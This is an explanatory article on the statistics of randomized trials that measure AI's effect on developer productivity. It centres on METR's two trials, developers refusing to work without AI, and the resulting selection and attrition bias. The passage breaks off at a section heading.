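# Randomized trials of AI assistance when participants refuse to work without AI

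## What does a trial of AI assistance compare, and why does it need work done without AI?

A randomized trial of AI assistance measures how much AI changes people's productivity. Researchers randomly choose which people may use AI, or which pieces of work may involve it, and compare the results with work done in a no-AI condition. In that condition, participants must work without generative AI, the kind that produces text or code. The change in productivity that AI causes is often called uplift, and a trial can measure it in time (hours per task), output (tasks finished) or the value of what people produce. Uplift can be negative, since AI can also slow people down. Because the word suggests a gain, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, prefers the neutral term "treatment effect".

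The no-AI condition was easy to arrange while most people already worked without AI, but by early 2026 it had become hard. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that a growing number of software developers were turning down its paid study because they did not want to work without AI.

Several groups want the estimates these trials produce. A firm that pays for AI tools needs to know whether the tools cause the output it sees or whether its most capable people adopted them first. Economists disagree about how much AI will add to growth, and measured effects on actual work are among the few pieces of hard evidence they have. People who track AI development care because AI companies employ many programmers, so better AI may arrive sooner if AI makes programmers much faster. METR gives this as its reason for continuing to study how AI affects programmers' speed.

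### One task, two completion times

A developer fixing a fault in a program would take a certain time with AI and a certain time without it. These are the job's two potential outcomes, and the effect of AI on the job is the difference between them. Nobody can observe that difference, because the developer fixes the fault only once. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Repeating the job does not solve the problem, because the developer already knows where the fault is the second time.

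In Holland's account, an effect is always relative to some alternative. "AI saves two hours" is incomplete until somebody specifies the alternative, and if that is working without AI, somebody has to do some work without it. Holland also requires that each person or task could have received either treatment, at least in principle. Developers who refuse to work without AI still meet this requirement because they could work without it, and the experienced ones did so for years. AI therefore has an effect on their productivity, as it does on anyone else's, but a trial they will not enter cannot measure it.

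What a trial can measure is an average. The table gives invented times for four tasks.

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

AI cuts the average from five hours to three. The time change, meaning the percentage difference in completion time with AI against without it, is

$$\frac{\text{average time with AI}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1 = \frac{3}{5} - 1 = -40\%,$$

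where a negative figure means that AI made the work faster.

Researchers see only one of the two numbers in each row of the table, so their result depends on how that number was picked. Suppose the developer decides, and uses AI only for the two longest tasks, C and D. Those average four hours with AI, while A and B average three hours without it, so AI appears to add an hour. AI actually saved an average of three hours on C and D, but without AI those tasks would have taken four hours longer on average than A and B. The raw comparison mixes the effect of AI with a difference that already existed between the tasks.

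Suppose a lottery, rather than the developer, chooses which two of the four tasks get AI. There are six possible draws. The measured difference ranges from five hours saved to one hour lost, but its average over all six draws is exactly two hours saved, which is the true figure. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016), a survey of statistical methods, shows that in general, under random assignment, the difference between the two group averages is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, meaning that it is right on average over the possible draws. The estimate from a single draw can be badly off with four tasks, but much less so with several hundred. This result also requires that giving AI to one task does not change how long another takes.

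Researchers can study AI assistance without random assignment. *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (Rubin, 1974), to which Holland traces this approach to causation, concluded that careful nonrandomized data are often reasonable and necessary, though Rubin's first advice was to randomize whenever possible. Asking people how AI affected their work is risky, because developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had shortened their tasks when it had lengthened them.

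### Randomizing the task, the person or the team

That first trial randomized tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had each developer list real tasks from their own projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then assigned each task to a condition, so the trial compared allowing AI with prohibiting it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. When it was prohibited, they could not use any generative AI, including code completion that runs on a language model, but they could still use search engines.

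In this design, every participant must do about half of the submitted work without AI and switch repeatedly between working with and without it. They must also name each task before they know whether they can use AI for it. The design uses participants efficiently because every developer, fast or slow, contributes tasks to both sides of the comparison.

If researchers randomize people instead of tasks, some participants keep AI for everything and the others give it up until the trial ends. Everyone who enrolls has to accept the risk of being assigned to the group without AI. METR expects this design to reduce the problem of withheld tasks but make recruitment harder. It also has less statistical power, meaning it is more likely to miss a real effect, because developers differ greatly in speed and each one works under only one condition.

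People who work together share tools and materials. An employee with AI may pass AI-written templates to colleagues in the no-AI group, or those colleagues may hear about the tool and quietly start using it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists both as threats to a trial, since both shrink the contrast between the groups. Randomizing whole teams keeps most of the sharing inside one condition, but it generally makes the results less precise, because a few large units provide less information than many small ones with the same total number of people. A whole team must also give up AI together, so one determined objector can keep the team out of the trial, or stay on the team and ignore the rule.

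### The effect of assignment and the effect of use

Researchers control the assignment. Whether people follow it is another matter, and this gives rise to two different quantities. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcome between the assigned groups, whatever their members actually did. In symbols, if $Y_i(\text{AI})$ is the outcome when chance assigns unit $i$ to AI and $Y_i(\text{no AI})$ the outcome when chance assigns it to the no-AI condition, the effect is

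$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[Y_i(\text{AI}) - Y_i(\text{no AI})\big].$$

The average effect of use is the average difference between the outcome when participants actually use AI and the outcome when they don't. If everyone follows their random assignment, this equals the average effect of assignment.

The intention-to-treat effect can differ widely from the average effect of using AI, even if participants ignore the ban on only some tasks. Suppose a large trial contains tasks like A, B, C and D in equal numbers, and developers assigned to do D tasks without AI use it anyway. The average time in the no-AI group falls from 5 hours to 3.5, while the AI group still averages 3. The intention-to-treat effect is therefore half an hour saved, a time change of about −14%, while the average effect of use is still two hours saved, or −40%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how this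 particular ban affected completion times, while the second measures how AI affected them.

The intention-to-treat effect keeps the full protection of random assignment, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it as the main analysis. It suits an employer who is deciding whether to offer AI to staff and expects some of them to ignore it. But Athey and Imbens point out that it depends on how people behaved in the trial, where incentives may differ from those outside. This weakness looks serious for AI, because a company can learn very little about what AI would do for its own programmers from how often developers break a ban in a study. Estimating the effect of using AI, rather than of being assigned to it, requires further assumptions. Even then, the estimate usually covers only the people whose use of AI follows their assignment ("compliers"),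 not those who use it regardless ("always-users").

### Four departures from the plan

A drug trial can often hide the control condition behind a dummy pill. Nobody can disguise the absence of an AI coding tool, so participants always know which condition they are in, and the ones who dislike working without AI can act on it. They have four opportunities, which come in this order:

1. Before the trial begins, people decline to join.
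2. After joining but before assignment, they withhold tasks that they do not want to do without AI. This is task selection.
3. After assignment, they ignore it, typically by using AI on work that should be free of it. This is noncompliance.
4. Also after assignment, they quit the trial or leave tasks unfinished, so that no outcome exists to record. This is attrition.

METR encountered refusals to join, withheld tasks and unfinished no-AI tasks in its second trial.

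Developers might withhold every D task before assignment because they don't want to spend eight hours on work that AI could do in two. The trial would then contain only A, B and C tasks, which average 4 hours without AI and 3.3 with it, a time change of −17%. That figure is correct for the tasks that entered the trial, but the change across all the developers' work is −40%. People who decline to join have the same kind of effect as withheld tasks, because participants have to consent and, as Athey and Imbens stress, nothing guarantees that those who agree resemble those who do not. Following the economist Angus Deaton, they add that results from nonexperimental studies do not automatically carry over to other settings either.

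Suppose the trial also includes the D tasks, but developers abandon every D task assigned to the no-AI group. The AI group still has all four kinds of task and averages 3 hours. The no-AI group has records only for A, B and C, and averages 4 hours. The measured time change is −25%, which is wrong both for all four kinds of task and for the three completed in both groups. Random assignment made the groups alike, but they now differ because the D tasks are missing from the no-AI group.

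Attrition biases the comparison when a task's chance of going missing depends on both its condition and how long it would have taken, which is what one would expect when people abandon work because it is slow without AI. If tasks go missing purely by chance, the trial only loses precision. If the same kinds of task go missing from both groups, the comparison still holds for the kinds that remain. When struggling members of the control group drop out, the apparent effect of AI should normally shrink, because the remaining members perform better on average and the gap to the AI group narrows. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives this same example but says that the dropout inflates the apparent effect.

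Noncompliance also happens after assignment, but every outcome is still recorded, so the assigned groups remain comparable. But noncompliance changes what the comparison measures, as with the −14% above.

### Refusal and ethics

*Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) argues that a medical trial may withhold a treatment only when there is "clinical equipoise", meaning that expert clinicians genuinely disagree about which treatment is better and the trial is designed so that it could settle the dispute. An investigator may have a firm preference without making the trial unethical, as long as the profession as a whole is undecided.

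Freedman treats refusal separately. Patients who decline to join a trial because they trust their own doctor's judgment are exercising a right, and their refusal does not show that the trial was flawed. Developers who will not work without AI are in much the same position. The no-AI condition might now fail a strict equipoise test, since many experts would expect AI to speed up a good deal of programming and are unsure mainly about how much. But the test is based on a physician's duty to give a sick person the best available care, and nobody has a comparable duty to give a programmer the fastest tool. The programmer loses time and patience. The case would be different if the AI were known to protect third parties, for example by catching tumors that radiologists miss, because the control condition would then harm patients.

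Money cannot make an unethical control condition acceptable, but refusing to work without AI is a preference, and better terms can change it for some people. METR thinks that cutting the hourly rate it paid participants probably added to the selection in its second trial.

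## What happened when METR repeated its trial with software developers?

METR ran two trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, in early 2025, AI made them slower. In the second, which began in August 2025, they appeared to be somewhat faster with AI, but so many developers were avoiding the no-AI condition that METR considers the estimate unreliable.

| | First trial | Second trial |
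|---|---|---|
| Period | February to June 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
| Projects | 14 | 143 |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 |
| Time change (confidence interval) | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: −18% (−38% to +9%); new: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

### The first trial

The 16 developers in the first trial knew their projects very well, having worked on them for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. On tasks where they could use AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best tools available at the time.

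The developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but the measured time increased by 19%. When Becker and colleagues asked them afterwards, the developers still estimated that AI had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut on average and 54 machine learning experts predicting 38%.

The forecasts also helped with the statistics. A comparison of the raw averages gives a time change of +34%, but the coin flips happened to send slightly longer tasks to the AI side. By the developers' own forecasts, the tasks that allowed AI would have taken 116 minutes on average without it, against 106 minutes for the no-AI tasks. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

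$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 for tasks that allowed AI and 0 for the rest, $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ compares the two conditions for tasks with the same forecast, and the time change is $e^{\beta} - 1$. A $\beta$ of about 0.17 gives +19%. The correction does not introduce bias, because the developers made their forecasts before they knew which tasks would allow AI.

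Developers recorded their screens, which let METR check whether they followed the rules. Reviewers labeled 54 recordings of no-AI tasks and found AI use in three of them, or about 6%. At least one of the three cases looked accidental. In the 44 labeled recordings of tasks that allowed AI, developers went without it about 16% of the time. METR also excluded all the work of one other developer, who had cheated widely in the first batch of tasks. The overall rate of AI use on no-AI tasks may be higher than 6%, because reviewers started with the shorter recordings and developers are presumably more tempted to use AI on long tasks.

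The recordings also provided a check on developers' self-reported completion times. On tasks with both measures, the time change was +25% based on recording length and +24% based on self-reports.

Attrition was low and fairly even. Developers did not get to seven no-AI tasks and six tasks that allowed AI. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because a task turned out to be too hard, and Becker and colleagues found no sign that they dropped tasks because of whether AI was allowed.

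One participant, Domenic Denicola, maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and completed 19 tasks over about a month of weekends. In Denicola's account, the recordings discouraged distraction because someone was always watching, and the no-AI tasks just meant sitting down and coding. Two of the AI tasks, forecast to take 30 minutes and one hour, each took more than four hours. AI made some repetitive tasks more fun, but probably not faster.

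Other participants also seem to have liked AI more than their completion times would justify, since 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. People may not want to give up a tool even if it slows them down, so the later refusals do not necessarily show that AI made developers faster.

Becker and colleagues had warned in the paper's appendix that developers who rely heavily on AI might decline to take part because they would lose it on half their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but after the trial one developer said they were unlikely to join a future round for this reason.

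### The second trial

METR began the second trial to see how the effect was changing as AI improved. During 2025, many open-source developers started using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent can work through a whole programming task, editing files and running tests, while the developer does something else.

The second trial kept the basic design of the first. Ten developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones where AI might help more.

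*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports that with AI, tasks took returning developers an estimated 18% less time and new developers 4% less. Both confidence intervals, the ranges of true values reasonably compatible with the data, run from a clear speed-up to a 9% slowdown, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

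The swing from +19% to −18% is harder to dismiss as luck. Judging by their intervals, if the two estimates are independent, chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty. Better AI could explain the swing, but so could differences between the trials. The −18% covers only ten of the 16 developers behind the +19%, those who agreed to come back. They also worked on different tasks, for a third of the pay, when many participants were choosing their tasks with the coin flip in mind.

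METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, based partly on conversations with participants. It considers the trial itself only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### How developers avoided working without AI

The trial's biggest problems were that developers refused to join and withheld tasks. They refused even though METR would pay them and they could choose their own tasks. One developer from the first trial, asked to join the second, was "torn" between wanting to help and liking AI too much to give it up.

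Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined the trial told METR in a survey that they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared going back to working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

The 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, so a developer who withheld one task out of thirty counts the same as one who withheld twenty. METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which limits the effect on its results. But it expects the missing ones to be those AI helps most, so the results probably understate the speed-up.

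Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once it was assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. In the first trial, missed commitments had removed almost the same number of tasks from each condition.

Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took. A developer might set an agent to work, spend 40 minutes on something unrelated and then take 10 minutes to check the result. That task would take 10 minutes of the developer's attention but 50 minutes from start to finish. If it would take 30 minutes without AI, then using the agent saves 20 minutes of attention but delays completion by 20 minutes. This was much less of a problem in the first trial, where, by Domenic Denicola's account, developers worked on one task at a time.

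Some developers also told METR that they had started taking on tasks that suited agents, or that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. For example, their code might have more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, which completion times do not capture.

METR judged the problems with unfinished tasks, time records and the nature of the work to be less severe than the refusals and withheld tasks. The problem with time records may be more serious than METR judged, though. *Progress Report December* (2026), METR's short summary of its recent work, gives the use of several agents at once as one of two reasons the method is unreliable. Paying developers more might bring back those who refused, but it would not settle how to count the time an agent spends working alone.

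### The pay cut

Between the two trials, METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which makes the refusals hard to interpret. AI had improved, so developers had more to lose by giving it up, but METR was also offering them less money.

If the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without is assigned to the no-AI condition, the developer has to work 18 extra hours. METR would pay $2,700 for those hours at the old rate and $900 at the new one. A developer who values an hour at $100 would gain $900 at the old rate and lose $900 at the new one. The lower rate might therefore lead that developer to withhold a task they would have submitted in the first trial, even if AI had not improved.

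For the first trial, Becker and colleagues considered paying bonuses for finished tasks instead of an hourly rate, but worried that developers would split up their tasks or lower their standards. They expected hourly pay to have little effect beyond encouraging developers to take part. If they were right, a pay cut would mainly hurt recruitment, where much of the repeat trial's trouble appeared.

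Pay is probably not the main cause. The developer who did not want to return after the first trial had been earning $150 an hour. METR's interviews and surveys also point mainly to developers' growing expectations of AI, and the participants it quotes talk about how unpleasant it is to work without AI rather than about money. But people can misjudge their own motives, and a developer who finds working without AI unpleasant at $50 an hour might still put up with it at $150.

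METR could have separated the two causes by randomly offering some developers $150 and others $50. Because it changed the rate for everyone, nobody can tell how many refusals higher pay would have prevented. The rise in refusals is therefore a poor measure of how much more useful AI had become.

### Two common misreadings

METR ran a second trial and published the results and data in February 2026, though developers' refusals to work without AI made the results hard to interpret. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), the trial was already running with about 40 developers, who had completed around 300 tasks, more than in the whole first trial. The total later passed 800. Some accounts wrongly say that the second trial never happened. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* (2026), for example, reported that METR had tried to repeat its study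 in February 2026, could not because developers refused, and published a survey instead.

The −18% estimate from the second trial comes from ten developers, and its interval includes zero. The estimate for the other 47 was −4%. In an outside reanalysis of the public data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimates about −6% for the whole sample. Other accounts treat the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, rightly rejects this reading, though he also writes that METR "couldn't complete" the experiment.

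Calling the result "an 18% productivity boost" also confuses time saved with added output. Someone who needs 18% less time per task can finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours, because 1/0.82 is about 1.22.

The smaller figures do not show that AI barely helps, either. They come from the same trial, with the same developers and tasks missing.

### METR's six alternatives

METR listed six ways to keep studying the question. Three of them still require somebody to work without AI:

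- Shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more developers to accept the no-AI condition and stick to it.
- METR could give developers a fixed task to do with or without AI, which would stop them from withholding tasks, although its first pilot with a fixed task, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models instead.
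- METR could randomize developers rather than tasks, so that each one uses AI either for everything or for nothing.

The other three avoid the no-AI condition:

- Researchers could study existing records of AI use, from detailed transcripts of developers' sessions with AI to broad statistics, such as the roughly 4% of code changes on the hosting site GitHub that Claude Code had written by early 2026.
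- Questionnaires could still be useful if METR chose the questions carefully and combined them with studies of how developers spend their time, even though people judge their own speed-up badly.
- METR could test which tasks agents can complete on their own, which has a bearing on how much they could add to a developer's productivity.

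## How do refusals and withheld tasks bias the result?

Developers who withhold a task or stay out of a trial mostly do so because they expect to lose a lot by working without AI. Economists call this selection on expected gain, and their standard model of it is the Roy model. In 1951, Andrew Roy imagined a community in which everyone chooses between hunting and fishing. People choose whichever they expect to pay better, so the hunters are not a random sample, and their catch is a poor guide to what the fishers would bring home if they hunted.

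In a trial that randomizes tasks, developers choose which tasks to submit. They have an even chance of having to do each submitted task without AI, so the more time they expect AI to save on a task, the less willing they are to submit it. Tasks with large expected gains therefore tend to be left out of the trial. For the same reason, people who expect AI to save them more time are less willing to join.

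### The arithmetic of withheld tasks

Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is

$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 23\%.$$

Now suppose the developers withhold half of the 40 high-gain tasks. The trial receives 80 tasks, of which 60 are low-gain and 20 are high-gain, and the average saving on those is

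$$\frac{60 \times 5\% + 20 \times 50\%}{80} = 16.25\%.$$

The 16.25% saving is correct for the 80 tasks that entered the trial, because the coin flip comes after the other 20 are withheld. It would be a mistake to read it as the saving on all 100 tasks. The trial's own data would not reveal this mistake, and a larger trial with the same selection would only estimate the 16.25% more precisely.

More generally, let $S$ be the saving on submitted tasks, $M$ the saving on the missing ones, and $m$ the missing tasks' share of the total working time without AI. Then

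$$\text{true saving} = (1-m)\,S + m\,M,$$

and the trial falls short of the truth by $m(M-S)$. In the example that is 0.2 × (50 − 16.25), or 6.75 percentage points. The trial measures $S$ but neither $m$ nor $M$.

METR takes some comfort from its belief that only a minority of tasks are missing. But $m$ is a share of hours, and the missing tasks may be long ones, like the 20-hour tasks that one developer avoided. Imagine 90 two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, plus ten tasks that take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. All 100 would take 380 hours without AI and 191 with it, a saving of 50%. If developers withhold the ten long tasks, the trial finds 5%. It has lost a tenth of the tasks but more than half of the hours. (METR's regression works with logarithms, which gives long and short tasks roughly equal weight. On that measure the full set would show a saving of about 24%, still far above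 5%.)

Trials underestimate the time AI saves by even more when enthusiasts refuse to join. Suppose the 100 two-hour tasks in the earlier example are split evenly among ten developers. Two enthusiasts have eight high-gain tasks each, and the other eight developers have three each. If the enthusiasts refuse to join and the others withhold half of their high-gain tasks, the trial includes 56 low-gain tasks and 12 high-gain ones. It would measure a saving of 13%, but the saving across all 100 tasks is 23%.

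Some task selection also occurred in METR's first trial. Ruben Bloom (2025), in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, recalled not wanting to risk the no-AI condition on tasks that felt important or daunting. Bloom also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to write up as neat tasks. AI might have sped those projects up more, so leaving them out can remove high-gain tasks even when the reason isn't reluctance to work without AI. METR's instructions also favored smaller tasks. Becker and colleagues asked developers to submit tasks of at most two hours or split up longer ones, and one participant described the result as the usual work "but sampled from the small end".

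### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR argues that the missing developers and tasks probably make its second estimate a lower bound, meaning that AI saves at least as much time as the trial found. This is true only if $M$ is larger than $S$. AI must actually help more, on average, with the tasks developers withhold than with the ones they submit. It is not enough for developers to expect that it will.

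The first trial gives some reason for doubt, because its participants overestimated AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points. That figure comes from METR (2026), which reports on a later survey of technical workers. METR knows of no other study that has both survey answers and experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error in developers' expectations. In the table, developers always withhold the 20 tasks on which they expect the largest savings, but the accuracy of their expectations varies. The true saving across all 100 tasks is 23% in every case.

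| How expectations relate to true gains | Low-gain and high-gain tasks submitted | Saving the trial finds |
|---|---|---|
| Developers expect most where AI helps most | 60 and 20 | 16.25% (too low) |
| Expectations are unrelated to true gains | 48 and 32 | 23% (correct) |
| Developers expect most where AI helps least | 40 and 40 | 27.5% (too high) |

In the middle row, developers withhold an effectively random fifth of their tasks (12 low-gain and 8 high-gain), so the trial loses only some precision. In the bottom row, they withhold 20 low-gain tasks, so the trial's estimate becomes an upper bound.

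The bottom row is more plausible than it may look. Developers might hope for the most help with big, daunting changes to a mature project, but participants in the first trial reported that AI did worse in large and complex code. One of them thought a change was too big for AI, which introduced as many errors as it fixed. Bloom's "daunting" tasks could have been like this.

A uniform overestimate, however, would not weaken METR's argument. Developers who add 40 percentage points to the true saving on every task will expect 45% where AI saves 5% and 90% where it saves 50%. They will still withhold the high-gain tasks, so the top row applies. The lower-bound claim depends on whether developers can rank their tasks by how much AI helps, and they could do this well while misjudging the overall level.

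### Can developers tell where AI helps most?

The best evidence that refusals and withheld tasks can bias the result comes from the first trial. Becker and colleagues divided its tasks into three groups of roughly similar size by how much time developers' forecasts implied AI would save. The slowdown shrank steadily across the groups as the forecast saving rose. In the highest group, where developers expected AI to save at least a third of the time, AI did not slow them down.

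Their rankings may also be right because AI seemed to help more with unfamiliar work. Developers rated their experience with each type of task before they knew its condition, and the slowdown was larger for tasks they knew well. One participant, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, thought a task would have taken three more hours without AI. Developers can easily tell in advance that a task is unfamiliar, and might use that to judge where AI will be useful.

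In the trial, developers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times on tasks that allowed AI and 0.59 on tasks that did not. These figures show that developers can tell long tasks from short ones, but they are weak evidence that developers know where AI helps most. A developer who believed that AI halves the time of every task could score just as well.

The evidence from the three groups is also limited. Each group contained only about 80 tasks, and Becker and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to support firm conclusions about subsets of the data. The groups also include only tasks that developers were willing to submit. Even in the group where developers expected the most from AI, the trial found roughly no effect. If the tasks missing from the first trial were like this group and made up a fifth of the work, including them would change the estimate from +19% to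 about +15%, a small correction in the direction that METR expects.

The case for correct ranking is stronger for the second trial because some expected gains were so large. A developer who expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to 2 expects a 90% saving. If that estimate is 40 percentage points too high, AI still saves half the time, far more than the trial found on average. The estimate would have to be off by more than twice the average error in the first trial for AI to make no difference.

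The claim about missing people has weaker support. METR believes that it is losing the developers with the most optimistic expectations, and probably the most active users of AI. In its survey, people who used AI more reported larger gains, but the first trial gave reason to doubt such self-reports. In that trial, developers' previous experience with AI tools made no meaningful difference to the measured effect. The one apparent exception was a developer who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours and seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had actually used Cursor for over 100 hours. Adding that person's tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users down to about zero.

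All of this evidence involves early-2025 tools, and skill may matter more with agents. The trial was far too small to show which individuals benefited. METR told Bloom that the effect on Bloom's own work could be anywhere from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speed-up.

METR describes its estimate as a likely lower bound for "these developers". If that means the 57 who took part, the claim depends only on the tasks they withheld, which is the better-supported half of the argument. If it means experienced open-source developers in general, the claim also requires that AI helps those who refused to take part more than those who did.

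Under either reading, the bound applies to the average result METR would get if it ran the trial many times. The actual estimate also contains chance error, so the −4% for new developers does not mean that AI saves them at least 4% of their time.

### How large could the bias be?

In the outside reanalysis of the second trial's data, TFD separated the tasks for which developers' forecasts implied that AI would save at least an hour. AI cut completion times by about 12% on those tasks, compared with 5% on the rest and 6% overall. This fits METR's argument, since developers expected more from AI on the tasks where it helped more. The figures also give a rough guess at the size of the bias. But TFD did not estimate their uncertainty, and chose the one-hour cutoff after another version gave odd results and some experimenting suggested that a high threshold produced a bigger contrast.

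TFD also estimated an effect for each developer, the largest of which was a 25% speed-up, and then tried to adjust for selection. The adjustment assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing ones resemble the high end of those in the trial. It adds the 7-point gap between 12% and 5% to the overall 6%, then averages the resulting 13% with the original 6% to get 9.5%. The same calculation raises the top developer's 25% to 28.5%. The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%, based on these rounded figures, and TFD reports 20%.

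As TFD acknowledges, this adjustment cannot correct for selection, because the data contain nothing about the missing tasks. It substitutes submitted tasks for the missing ones, which developers withheld because they thought they were different. The assumption that half of tasks are missing is also generous, because METR's figure of 30% to 50% is a share of developers, not of tasks.

The next table shows how much the calculated saving depends on these guesses. It applies the formula for the true saving to TFD's overall estimate, so $S$ is 6% throughout.

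| Share of work missing | AI saves 0% on it | AI saves 12% | AI saves 50% | AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| 30% | 4% | 8% | 19% | 31% |
| 50% | 3% | 9% | 28% | 48% |

If the missing tasks resemble the submitted tasks with high forecasts, where AI saved 12%, the bias is small even when half the work is missing. If they resemble tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it, losing a tenth of the work is enough to hide more than half of the true saving. TFD's 20% is quite possible, but so are 7% and 30%.

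METR could narrow down the rows of this table by asking developers to list the tasks they withhold and give a forecast for each. Statistical bounds for missing outcomes would also require knowing how many outcomes are missing. To choose between the columns, someone would have to do some of the withheld tasks without AI.

### Randomization bias and the job-training trial

Economists met this problem long before AI. In work that first appeared in the early 1990s, the economist James Heckman argued that random assignment can change who takes part in a program, and called the resulting error randomization bias. The statistical theory of experiments grew up in agriculture, where a plot of land cannot refuse a fertilizer trial. People can, and Heckman (2020), in *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited*, sets out when this matters. A randomized trial still gives the average effect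 for a program's ordinary participants if any one of three conditions holds:

- Random assignment does not affect who takes part.
- The program has the same effect on everyone.
- The effect varies, but how much people would gain has no influence on whether they take part.

METR's second trial clearly fails the first condition. The second is hard to believe, because AI might save almost nothing on one task and 18 hours on another. That leaves the third, which is the case above where developers' expectations are unrelated to their true gains. METR's lower-bound argument depends on this condition also failing, and in a particular direction.

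Heckman's main example is a randomized evaluation of training under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), a US government program for poor people looking for work that operated through more than 600 local training centers. The Department of Labor paid for the evaluation in the late 1980s. Chance would decide whether an applicant got training. The evaluators wanted a random sample of centers but gave up that plan because most of the centers they first contacted refused. They approached over 200 centers to find 16 that would take part (Heckman and Smith, 2000, *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates*). Heckman puts the refusal rate at more than 90%.

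Of the 228 centers that the evaluators contacted, about 62% worried about the ethics and public relations of random assignment, and 55% worried about denying services to the control group. In addition, 48% thought that finding extra applicants for a control group would make it harder to meet their recruitment goals.

To persuade centers to join, the evaluators increased the compensation sevenfold, eventually paying nearly $1 million in total. For some centers, they also cut an applicant's chance of being assigned to the control group from one half to as little as one sixth.

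A trial of AI assistance could copy this last concession. Developers might submit more of their high-gain tasks if each had only a one-in-six chance of being assigned to the no-AI condition. However, the estimate would be less precise for the same number of tasks. If completion times vary about equally in both conditions, the variance of the estimate is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the share of tasks without AI. This expression equals 4 when $p$ is one half and 7.2 when $p$ is one sixth, so the trial would need 80% more tasks to match the precision of an even split.

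The JTPA evaluation found that training reduced young men's earnings over the next 18 months and had a negligible effect on young women's. In response, Congress cut the program's funding for young people from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995.

Heckman and Smith tested how much these findings depended on which centers took part. They drew 100,000 random samples of 15 centers, allowing repeats, from the study's centers that had enrolled young people, and recalculated the overall effect for each sample. For young women, the middle 90% of the results ran from a loss of $648 to a gain of $312. For young men, the effect was almost always negative but was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 53% of the samples. Some of this variation may be noise, because each center had few young trainees and tests could not rule out that training had the same effect at every center. The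 simulation also could not include the centers that refused to take part, which might have differed more.

The comparison with METR's trial is limited because the refusals had different causes. In the JTPA evaluation, the centers refused, and their main objections had little to do with how much training helped the trainees, so those objections don't show whether the missing centers would have raised or lowered the estimate. Developers refuse because of what they think AI does for them, which gives METR at least some basis for guessing the direction of its bias.

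Medical researchers have sometimes been able to follow the people who refused. In a cirrhosis trial that Heckman cites, patients randomly assigned to go without the treatment died at a substantially lower rate than patients who had declined to take part, although both groups received the same alternative care. The people who refused must therefore have differed from the participants in some way that affected survival. METR could try a similar comparison, but only for work done with AI. Developers who refuse to give up AI might still let researchers time their work with it, which would show whether they differ from participants doing similar tasks with AI, but their times without AI would remain unknown.

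## What if participants use AI anyway, or quit?

Developers who join a trial and submit their tasks can still avoid working without AI. They can use AI on a task assigned to be done without it (noncompliance) or leave the task unfinished (attrition). Researchers can handle these problems better than withheld tasks, because they know which tasks entered the trial, which condition each was randomly assigned to and, in trials like METR's, how long the developer expected it to take. But they lose this advantage if they group the tasks by what developers did with them.

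### Three ways to analyze a broken ban

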